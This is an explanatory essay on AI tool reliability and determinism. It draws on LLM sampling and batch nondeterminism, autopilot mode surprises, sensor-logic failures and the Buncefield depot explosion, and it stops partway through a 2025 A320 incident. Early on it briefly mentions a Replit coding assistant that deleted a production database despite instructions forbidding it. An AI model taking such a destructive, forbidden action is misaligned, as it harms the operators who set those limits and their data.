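# Should AI tools that fail unpredictably be replaced by deterministic ones? Lessons from aviation and industrial control

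## What deterministic, predictable and reliable mean

An automated aid is a machine that senses, advises or acts on part of a task for which a person remains responsible. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot and the alarm system in a refinery's control room. Newer examples are language models, which generate text, and AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out actions such as editing code or issuing refunds. An operator is the person who supervises or uses the aid, such as a pilot, a control-room worker or an office worker.

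Many AI tools do well on average but fail in ways their operators cannot foresee. One proposed remedy is to replace them with deterministic tools, which always do the same thing in the same situation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the motive for this, arguing that a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. It points to flight software and reactor protection systems, where engineers insist on deterministic behaviour. One of its contrasting examples is a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

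An average success rate doesn't show whether a tool's failures are predictable. Suppose two tools each process nine invoices in ten correctly. The first fails on every invoice in a foreign currency and only on those, while the second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any invoice. If an office using the first tool has noticed the pattern, it can send foreign-currency invoices to a clerk and trust the tool with the rest. Otherwise it has to check every invoice, as does an office using the second tool.

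"Replace" is also ambiguous. It can mean *removal*, where people do the work with whatever they had before the AI tool. It can mean *substitution*, where a deterministic program takes over the same job. Or it can mean *confinement*, where the AI tool stays but fixed rules limit what it can do. Take an agent that handles refund requests. Under removal, a clerk reads the complaints. Under substitution, a program pays out if the order is less than thirty days old and refuses otherwise. Under confinement, the language model still reads the complaint and proposes a refund, but ordinary code blocks any payment above a set sum. Substitution usually reduces coverage, the share of real cases a tool can handle, because customers complain about things no rule-writer thought of. Confinement keeps most of the coverage, but the tool can still behave in unforeseeable ways within the limits. Evidence for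 one of these policies often doesn't support the others.

### Four examples

A tool is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its input and its internal state (whatever it has stored from earlier) are the same. A tool is probabilistic if chance affects its outputs, or if they rest on statistical inference, so that they are only likely to be correct. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, draws a similar line between AI that follows explicitly defined rules and AI whose statistical methods yield outputs "with a given probability of error". A program that computes a statistical guess by exactly the same steps every time is both deterministic and probabilistic, because its execution never varies but its guess is only likely to be correct.

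Reliability is how often, or for how long, a tool does its job correctly under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses nearly the same definition, including the reference to conditions. A tool is predictable if a particular person can foresee what it will do and where it will fail. Unlike determinism and reliability, predictability depends on the person as well as the tool.

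In an old household thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes an electrical contact, which turns on the heating. The thermostat is deterministic, but its output depends on its state as well as the temperature. Between the switching points, the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. The thermostat is also predictable, because after a day or two the householder can foresee what it will do, and reliable, because it works for years. These three properties don't always occur together, though devices like this make it easy to assume that they do.

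A modern autopilot is deterministic too. Given the same sensor readings, settings and stored state, it issues the same commands. But its next command may depend on a setting the pilot entered twenty minutes ago, or on a change of state the pilot did not notice, so pilots are sometimes surprised by what it does. Researchers call this an automation surprise, which happens when the automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect.

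The next throw of a fair die is unpredictable, but we can predict that 600 throws will give about 100 sixes, and very probably between 80 and 120. A casino can plan its finances around such predictions. Engineers treat worn parts the same way. The IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, notes in its entry for *Random Failure* that the rate of such failures may be predictable, even though whether a given failure occurs cannot be predicted with certainty.

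Language models are hard to classify. In principle they are as deterministic as a thermostat, but users often cannot predict their answers, and in practice the same question can produce different answers at different times.

### Why a language model varies from run to run

A trained network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, called weights, that training has set. The network takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. Nothing in this step involves chance. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. A standard formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

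$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how spread out the probabilities are. At *T* = 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637 and denies the request with probability 0.019. These probabilities become 0.453 and 0.079 at *T* = 2, and 0.869 and 0.001 at *T* = 0.5. The software then draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

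Chance enters at the draw, which the software makes using a pseudo-random number generator. This algorithm produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed, so a developer who controls everything else can replay the run exactly by reusing the seed. A developer can also avoid the draw by setting the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software usually just takes the highest-scoring token each time. If the weights, prompt, settings and numerical environment are also fixed, the model is a deterministic function of its input.

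Hosted language models, which run on a provider's servers, still vary at temperature zero. Horace He traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1230 and round the result to 1230, and adding another 4 would give 1230 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1238 and round that to 1240.

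The calculations inside a language model almost never depend on which part finishes first. In He's example, the same matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on the same data on a graphics processor, gives results that agree to the last bit. Many engineers had supposed that the order of additions varies because the graphics processors that run these models do thousands of additions at once and include each result as it finishes.

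The results of a model's calculations depend on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. When the batch is large, each processor core can carry out a whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, that would leave cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and add up the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which changes the last digits of the result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper arguing against deterministic inference, describes the usual effect as tiny and harmless, because the highest-scoring token stays highest. But when two tokens are almost tied, the difference can swap them, and the rest of the text may then change too.

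Whether the system is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. The server gives the same outputs whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. A single user sees only their own request, cannot see how busy the server is, and gets results that vary even when that request stays the same.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then substituted its own routines, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, a job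 that had taken 26 seconds took 55 with the new routines and 42 after some tuning.

That experiment counted distinct answers but did not check whether they were true. Where the answers first split, both versions were right, because Queens is in New York City. The fix makes the order of addition consistent but doesn't change the model's weights, so if the top-scoring token is wrong, the model will now give the same wrong answer every time it gets that prompt. The fix also doesn't guarantee the same answer when a user rewords the question, because a reworded question is a different input. Repeatability still helps anyone who needs to reproduce a fault to study it.

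Providers have not made it standard. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) describes temperature-zero output as still changing with the batch, and warns that test suites and evaluations routinely assume otherwise. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), storing numbers at higher precision helps but does not guarantee identical output. An agent's behavior also depends on more than the arithmetic. Hydari and Iqbal list the documents it retrieves, the databases and web pages it reads, the time-outs it meets and the model version the provider is running, none of which is fixed by setting a random seed.

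### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* quotes its definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from some form of degradation. A relay might corrode, for example, or a capacitor might dry out. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing, procedures or documentation (*systematic failure*, 2014). Replacing a corroded relay fixes the random failure, but replacing a part doesn't fix a systematic failure because the new part has the same flaw.

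Systematic failures were the primary cause of most of the 34 control-system incidents that Britain's Health and Safety Executive analysed for its booklet *Out of control* (2003). Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44%, and design and implementation accounted for another 15%, according to FMLink's article *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. In these cases, people had written the wrong requirements, or built them wrongly, before anyone switched the equipment on. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, though the regulator still stood by its findings when it reissued the booklet.

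All software failures are systematic, because a program does not wear out. Probability still has a place in judging a deterministic program, although readers of a note in IEC 61508 might conclude otherwise. According to the note, which a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list reproduced in *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but cannot do the same for systematic failures.

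Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who studied software reliability at City University in London, think the terminology misleads people. A program that has failed once on a particular combination of input, stored state and timing will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) accept this in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, but call it a "rather limited form of determinism". It describes how a fault turns into a failure, whereas an operator experiences a sequence of failures over months of use. That sequence looks random because nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which of the untried ones would trigger a fault, since developers would have fixed any fault they knew about.

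If a billing program mishandles 29 February, chance plays no part in the failure, but the clerk who uses it sees a program that ran properly for more than a thousand days and then suddenly failed. Most triggers are far more obscure than a leap day. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They conclude that even a deterministic program has a probability of failure, and that this probability holds only for a given pattern of use. Two sites that run the same software can therefore see quite different reliability.

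The standard's critics accept its account of the mechanism, but they think a number for systematic failures is worth having. For anyone choosing between tools, the critics have the better case, because an operator comparing a language model with a rule-based program needs to know how often each goes wrong, and calling the program's failures systematic does not make them fewer. The benefit of switching to the rule-based program is that an engineer can reproduce a failure, find its cause and remove it for good, but this does not by itself help the operator predict the next one.

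Much of what people like about the thermostat comes from its simplicity. Littlewood and Strigini compare the metal-strip thermostat with one that runs on software. Both may be deterministic, but there is more to get wrong in the software version. They also doubt the advice to "build it in hardware instead", because hardware that performs an equally complicated function may be just as hard to check. They concede that working in hardware might push designers to build something simpler, though it would do less.

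### Predictable to whom?

Deterministic software can still be hard for its users to predict. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2000 that users of ordinary office software often find its behaviour only approximately predictable. They frequently cannot tell a fault in the program from their own misunderstanding of it, and they tend to blame themselves. The programmer who wrote the function they are using may find it perfectly predictable. NIST similarly notes that the developer of an AI system may perceive its characteristics differently from the organisation that deploys it.

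People also base their predictions on different evidence. The programmer has the source code. A regulator may have test records, which are only as good as the match between the tests and real use. The householder with the thermostat has a winter's experience, and someone who started using a language model last week has a few dozen answers, most of them probably right. Rabanser and colleagues use the confidence that an AI agent reports in its own work, and count an agent as predictable to the extent that its confidence is high when it succeeds and low when it fails. An agent could do well by that measure while giving a different answer on every run, and a fully deterministic program that reports no confidence gives its operator no such evidence. So when somebody promises that a replacement will be predictable, it matters who will be able to predict its behavior and from what evidence.

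## How deterministic autopilots surprise pilots

Deterministic automation still surprises airline pilots, often when every part of it is working as its designers intended. This happens even though pilots train for a particular type of aircraft, repeat that training in simulators and work with the same automation several times a week.

An autopilot steers the aircraft, and an autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, usually to hold a chosen speed. A flight management computer stores the route and works out when to climb, turn and descend. All three have modes, which are states that determine what a command does. Caps lock, for example, gives a keyboard two modes. Typing a password with caps lock on by mistake is a mode error, a command that would have been right in the other mode.

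In 1980 Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, who studied how pilots use cockpit equipment, argued that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a cockpit task but whether they should. Wiener later collected the questions that pilots asked about the computers in newer airliners. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) extended the list, which includes "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Wiener also wrote of "clumsy automation", which adds work when the crew is busiest. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods built on that idea in their studies of the flight management computer. In 1997 they and Charles Billings published a handbook chapter called "Automation Surprises", and the name has remained in use.

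### How a surprise develops

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb to 10,000 feet, and the pilot enters that altitude. At 9,500 feet the autopilot automatically switches to altitude capture, a mode meant to ease the aircraft into level flight. The controller then changes the clearance to 9,000 feet. The pilot enters the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing without leveling off at either one.

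The autopilot behaved deterministically, but it responds to a new altitude differently in capture mode than in an ordinary climb, so the same pilot action had a different effect after the switch. The height at which capture begins varies with the aircraft's speed and height. The pilot cannot set it, and the cockpit displays only sometimes show it. Hand-flying doesn't prepare pilots for this, because a pilot flying by hand would just lower the nose.

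According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the pilots' mental model (their idea of how it works) has a gap, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A command that the pilot gave for another purpose can also change the mode as a side effect. Crews generally don't notice from their displays that the automation is doing something they didn't expect. They notice when the aircraft flies through its target altitude or misses the point where it should have started down, which may leave little time to recover.

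Nikolic and Sarter (2005), in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, had twelve Boeing 747-400 pilots each fly a one-hour simulator scenario with events designed to test their knowledge of the automation. The pilots generally completed the flight successfully, but poor feedback delayed their detection of problems, which made the problems worse. They rarely worked out what had caused a disturbance, partly for lack of knowledge and partly for lack of time.

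In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe looked for the gaps in pilots' knowledge. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of cases in which automation worked properly but did something unexpected. The altitude-capture case was one of five, though the altitudes above are invented. Each pilot explained three cases, and 178 questionnaires were complete enough to use.

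| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots giving only correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that leads to the runway | The turn onto the beam was too sharp for the autopilot's programmed limits | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot entered a lower altitude | The autopilot was already in capture mode | 49% |
| Flew straight on after take-off when told to turn | The autopilot does not accept turns below a certain height | 48% |
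| Did not join the approach to a new runway | The change of runway left a gap in the stored route | 29% |
| Missed the altitude limits in a programmed descent | The computer could not meet them from the aircraft's position, height and speed | 21% |

Pilots did best on the first case, where a human flying by hand would face the same difficulty, and worst on the last two, which depend on calculations they cannot see. Flying experience did not explain the differences between pilots, although the captains averaged about 10,900 hours and the first officers about 2,400. Some of the pilots may never have flown an aircraft that behaves this way, so the scores probably understate what they know about their own equipment. Even so, many of them had not learned a deterministic machine's rules from years of watching it.

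### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in cloud. It descended far too steeply and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board (French Ministry of Transport and Tourism, *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile*, 1993).

The relevant part of the autopilot's control panel had two states. In HDG-VS, the autopilot followed a compass heading and a vertical speed in feet per minute, and in TRK-FPA, it followed a track over the ground and a flight-path angle in degrees. A button in the middle of the panel switched between them. In both states, a single knob further to the right set the vertical target, and a single window showed it. Pulling the knob started the descent. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident by the FAA, the US aviation regulator,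 a downward flight-path angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". Small letters in the window identified the state, but the digits were three times as large.

The captain had told the co-pilot that the approach called for an angle of 3.3 degrees. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, so at a typical approach speed of 145 knots and with no wind, that angle gives a descent of

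$$145 \times 101.3 \times \tan 3.3^\circ \approx 850 \text{ feet per minute.}$$

The investigators' figure was about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft was flying at 180 to 190 knots, and at that speed the right angle would have meant descending at roughly 1,050 to 1,100 feet per minute. It descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about three times as fast.

The flight recorder had not stored the autopilot's mode, so the investigators simulated the descent in both modes. Even the steepest angle the panel would accept, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute. They concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly following a vertical speed rather than an angle.

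The investigators were much less sure why. They called it "quite probable" that the pilots had forgotten to press the push-button, or had pressed an identical one near the knob, and believed they had selected an angle. They also called it "quite probable" that the captain knew the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode but dialled in "33" from memory without thinking about the units. They considered a faulty button, or a fault that corrupted the number on its way to the autopilot, "not very probable" but could not rule it out. According to the FAA's account, the investigators called the mix-up between angle and vertical speed "highly probable", which is stronger than their own wording. If either of the first two explanations is right, the autopilot carried out the command it received.

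The aircraft hit the mountain 58 seconds after starting its descent. After about 20 seconds, the vertical-speed needle had reached the end of its scale, at 2,000 feet per minute, and the indicator had turned amber. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed that the aircraft was speeding up and extended the airbrakes, but apparently did not ask why it was speeding up. The controller's directions had left the aircraft to one side of the approach path, and both pilots were concentrating on getting back to it. Their main display showed the heading, altitude and speed they had selected, but not the vertical target. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot had 61. Air Inter had not fitted the aircraft with a ground-proximity warning system.

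Other crews had made the same mistake and survived. The investigators found at least two very similar incidents in different countries, but the manufacturers and certification authorities had not heard of either. One airline had forbidden its pilots to use the flight-path angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training. After the accident, the display was changed to show a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300" instead of "-33".

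### Asiana 214, 2013

A mode can also disable a function the crew is relying on. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by the Korean airline Asiana hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

Asiana Flight 214 was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The aviation magazine AIN explains in *Asiana 214* that this altitude was 3,000 feet. The aircraft was already below it, so the automation began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. According to the NTSB, moving the levers switched the autothrottle to a mode called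 HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. The crew did not notice the change. The engines stayed at idle, the aircraft slowed and sank, and the pilots began to climb away too late.

The pilot took both actions to try to descend, but together they left the autothrottle switched on and no longer controlling the aircraft's speed. Asiana's procedures called for the crew to switch off both flight directors, which display steering cues, at the same time. According to AIN, this would have reset the autothrottle so that it controlled speed again. A pilot who did not know that rule would have had no reason to expect that switching off steering cues would affect engine thrust.

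### How common surprises are

Accidents like these are rare, but milder surprises are more common. *Automation surprise*, by De Boer and Hurts, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each has about three surprises a year. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) describes the same survey in more detail. The researchers recruited pilots through their union, through websites and at briefings before flights, and asked each to describe the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one per 110 flights. In 90% of cases the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. The estimate relies on pilots' memories, and pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to respond.

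Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, an article on an aviation website, reports a similar figure from a second survey. Joris Field surveyed 145 airline pilots and found an average of two mode confusions per pilot per year. The largest source was vertical navigation, in which the flight management computer controls climbs and descents. The article does not explain how Field chose the pilots or defined a confusion, so the agreement between the surveys is only rough support. Mode confusion is also narrower than surprise, so one would expect a lower number.

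Incident reports give more detail about causes, but they can't be used to measure how often surprises happen, because crews choose whether to file them. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a US database for reports from 2012 that mentioned cockpit automation. Of the 558 they found, 234 described a surprise. Of these surprises, 55% happened during arrival and approach, when pilots are busy and controllers often change their instructions. In 64% of the cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed.

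Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger in 213 cases. Pilots' own actions triggered 66% of these, though in about half of those the pilots were trying to follow a controller's instruction. The automation or another aircraft system apparently triggered 24%. Some surprises therefore began with a fault, such as the wrong sensor data that the next section covers, but most began when someone gave working equipment a command without foreseeing what it would do.

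### Comparing the machine with the pilot's idea of it

Engineers can look for some of these traps before an aircraft flies. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used a technique called model checking for this, and Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method for testing whether an interface gives operators enough information. The analyst writes one model of the machine's states and the events that move it between them, and a second, usually simpler, model of the states and events as the operator understands them. A program then steps through the possible sequences of events in both models at once and checks for points where they differ in an important way.

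In the altitude example, the pilot's model might have two states, *climbing to the selected altitude* and *level at the selected altitude*. The machine's model has a third state, *capture*. Both models start in the climb. As the aircraft nears 10,000 feet, the machine's model moves to capture while the pilot's model stays in the climb. When the pilot then enters 9,000 feet, the aircraft should level off there according to the pilot's model but not the machine's. The program reports this mismatch and the two events that led to it. The designers can change the autopilot's logic, display the third state more clearly or teach pilots about it, and then run the check again.

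A computer is good at this because the combinations multiply quickly. Twenty on-off settings have about a million combinations, far too many for a test pilot to try but easy for a program to search. But the result is only as good as the two models. The questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues showed that pilots don't all understand the autopilot the same way, so a check against one assumed pilot can miss another's misunderstanding. The check might also have passed the Strasbourg panel. "-33" and "-3.3" are different symbols, and a program that treats every difference in a display as visible to the operator would find nothing wrong. Somebody would have had to suspect that tired or busy people could mix them up, and build that into the operator's model.

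Model checking also needs an explicit list of states and transitions. Autopilot designers can supply one because they specify the mode logic that way. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and making the model's arithmetic repeatable would not reveal a set of modes that an analyst could compare with the user's expectations. Trying every prompt isn't feasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> prompts that are 100 tokens long. Ordinary programs can have too many states to check too, if they store enough information from earlier inputs. A company that replaces an AI tool with a deterministic one can run this check only if the new tool's behaviour depends on a manageable number of states.

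### Is the pilot or the design at fault?

Designers of automation have often blamed its users. Woods and Sarter collected typical responses from designers, including that the system "performed as designed" and that the pilots' behaviour was "erratic". A more careful theory, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, traces surprises to excessive trust, which leads operators to monitor the automation too little. Woods and Sarter see surprises as failures of coordination between the crew and the machine, which better feedback and training could both reduce. They reject the choice between human error and too much automation as explanations.

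In a third theory, from Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field, surprise is a normal part of making sense of events. People fit what they see to what they expect, and revise their understanding when the mismatch becomes too large. This theory describes the captain at Strasbourg fairly well. He expected a normal descent, so when he saw the speed rising, he treated it as a speed problem.

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to test the excessive-trust theory against the sense-making theory, and concluded that the answers favoured sense-making. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests:

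- **Trust.** Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% reported no loss of trust in the automation, whereas the excessive-trust theory predicts that even one bad experience can reduce trust considerably. But a pilot who realises that the automation correctly followed a mistaken command has little reason to trust it less.
- **Detection.** Some 89% said they had noticed the surprise themselves, without help from an alarm or a colleague. A survey of remembered surprises leaves out any that the pilot never noticed. In the incident reports that Trippe and Mauro studied, controllers noticed 69% of the course deviations before the pilots or at the same time.
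- **Causes.** The most common explanation, given for 63% of the surprises, was a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker count this as evidence that pilots misunderstood the system, since aircraft systems are so reliable, but they did not check what had happened in each case. They also report that excessive trust accounted for only 12% of answers. That is a share of the 315 reasons the pilots gave, and pilots could give several. As a share of the 180 surprises it is 21%, close to the 19% reported for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems.

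The survey does not show which theory is correct, and more than one could be true. A pilot can trust the automation too much because the display gives no reason to doubt it.

Accident investigators have tended to blame both the crew and the design. At Strasbourg they criticised the pilots for communicating poorly and skipping required checks of height against distance. They also found that the panel's design could have contributed to the accident, although they could not show it had caused the pilots' error. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the same commission argued that no amount of training could rule out lapses in cross-checking, and asked for an unambiguous display.

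The Asiana investigation put more weight on the crew. Its statement of probable cause, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, lists the pilots' mismanaged descent, their unintended deactivation of speed control, their poor monitoring of airspeed and their late decision to abandon the landing. The contributing factors include the complexity of the automation, Boeing's inadequate documentation and Asiana's inadequate training. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had relied too much on systems whose interactions they did not fully understand, according to Military Aerospace's *NTSB* (2014). Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have been designed to maintain speed even in HOLD, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014).

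The case for blaming the design is strongest when unrelated crews make the same mistake. The earlier incidents resembling Strasbourg involved different pilots in different countries using the same panel. Adding two zeros to the display helps every pilot who uses it, however well trained or attentive. Not every trap is so easy to remove. Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can make the automation itself much simpler, because it has to fly the aircraft through complicated and changing conditions with little help from the crew. They recommend teaching pilots, for each mode, what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is and what it will do when it reaches that target or fails to.

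## How deterministic controls fail

At Strasbourg and San Francisco, working automation carried out commands whose effects the pilots had not foreseen. Fixed logic can also fail without a wrong command. The rule may not cover a situation that later arises, a sensor may supply wrong data that the rule accepts, or equipment the rule depends on may break.

### Warsaw, 1993

An airliner has three main ways to slow down after landing. Spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, rise to cut lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards, and brakes act on the wheels. Spoilers at full extension and open reversers can be disastrous in the air, so the designers of the Airbus A320 programmed its computers to block both until the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor measures "on the ground" directly, so the designers had to define it by things that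 sensors do measure. In simplified form, the rule in 1993 was:

- **Spoilers** rise if each main landing-gear leg carries at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the wheels on both legs are turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots.
- **Thrust reversers** open only if each leg carries that load.

The pilots could not override either condition.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew knew about windshear, a sharp change in wind over a short distance, near the start of the runway, but did not know that the wind had changed direction or that the runway drained poorly, according to a database entry titled *Accident Details*. They came in fast, with the right wing low, to guard against a crosswind that had by then become a tailwind.

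According to the official report by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the right wheels touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left leg did not take its load for another nine seconds, during which the aircraft covered about 750 metres. The wheels were also slow to spin up on the flooded surface, so until then the aircraft met neither condition. When the left leg compressed, the spoilers rose and the reversers opened, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank, and burned. The first officer and a passenger died, according to RVS, a German research group that republished the report.

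The computers followed their specification, which treated the aircraft as landed only when both landing gear legs carried firm weight. An aircraft rolling on one leg over standing water did not meet that condition. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes, but added that design features had limited the crew's use of the brakes.

If the rule at Warsaw had required weight on only one leg, the spoilers and reversers could have worked several seconds earlier. But they would also have been more likely to deploy during a bounce, or in flight after a sensor fault. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed, and all 223 people on board died. Any rule that infers a situation from a few measurements has to trade the risk of failing to act when it should against the risk of acting when it shouldn't. For example, an office program that treats a parcel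 as delivered once the courier scans it will refuse the customer a refund if the courier then loses the parcel.

### Qantas 72, 2008

A rule that covers the right situations can still fail if its input data are false. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers acted on false data and pitched the nose down. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, states that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt to the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

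The computers issued the command to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not close to stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Three separate units on the A330 sent the computers this angle and other flight data. Two minutes before the pitch-down, one unit had started sending spikes, which are brief, badly wrong values. According to the findings reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*, the unit did not mark them as invalid.

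Airbus had provided for bad data. As the ATSB describes it, the filter worked like this:

1. The computers compared the angles from the three units. If one jumped away from the others, they ignored the new value and kept using the last good one for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the disagreement lasted more than a second, they stopped using that unit's angle for the rest of the flight.
3. If it was shorter, they went back to live data when the 1.2 seconds were up.

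A single short spike did no harm, because it ended before the computers read live data again. A long spike made the computers exclude the unit. But if a second short spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as a real angle.

According to the ATSB, quoted in Australian Aviation, this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. When Airbus developed the software in the early 1990s, it did not fully consider frequent spikes from one unit in its safety assessment.

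The Boeing 737 MAX had much less protection against bad data. Boeing had added a function that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the function used only one at a time, so a single sensor reading falsely high was enough to trigger it. It could trigger again after the pilots had corrected the aircraft's attitude. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Al Jazeera's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025) reports that the crashes were blamed on poorly designed flight control software. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and disables the function if they disagree.

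The A330 and the 737 MAX both ran deterministic software that put the aircraft into a dive in response to false angle-of-attack data. The A330's software failed only when the errors were spaced in a particular way, whereas one persistent error was enough on the 737 MAX. This is because the A330's designers put more checks between the sensor and the rule that used its data. But those checks were also rules, and they had a gap that nobody found for well over a decade.

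### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, began filling with petrol from a pipeline. A gauge sent the petrol level to a display in the control room and triggered three alarms set at successively higher levels. An independent high-level switch should have sounded another alarm and closed the valves if petrol reached it.

The tank's gauge stuck at about 3 a.m. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that its reading stayed flat while petrol kept arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour, and that the tank should have been full by 5.20 a.m. The three alarms compared the gauge's reading with their set levels. The reading never reached those levels, so the alarms stayed silent, as their logic required. The display and three alarms appeared to be four safeguards, but they all depended on one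 moving part.

The switch did not work either. BTW Media explains that it could stay disabled after a test unless somebody fitted a padlock correctly. According to the British regulators' report, *Buncefield* (2011), the people who installed and operated the switch did not fully understand the padlock's role. After the gauge stuck, roughly 1,400 cubic metres of petrol flowed in before it began to escape through the roof vents at about 5.37. The vapour exploded just after 6.01. The explosions and fire injured 43 people, according to CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion.

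The gauging system also let an operator enter the movement expected in a tank, and could raise an alarm if the reading didn't match, such as when it stayed flat while the tank was filling. But the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that this function appeared not to have the right settings for this tank, and that operators had not been using it properly.

The gauge jammed, as mechanical parts do, but the switch's failure was systematic, because its design would have misled anyone who did not know what the padlock was for.

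### The A320 recall, 2025

Computer memory can also go wrong. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the investigators' summary in *Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (NTSB Reports, 2025). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the pitch after four or five seconds.

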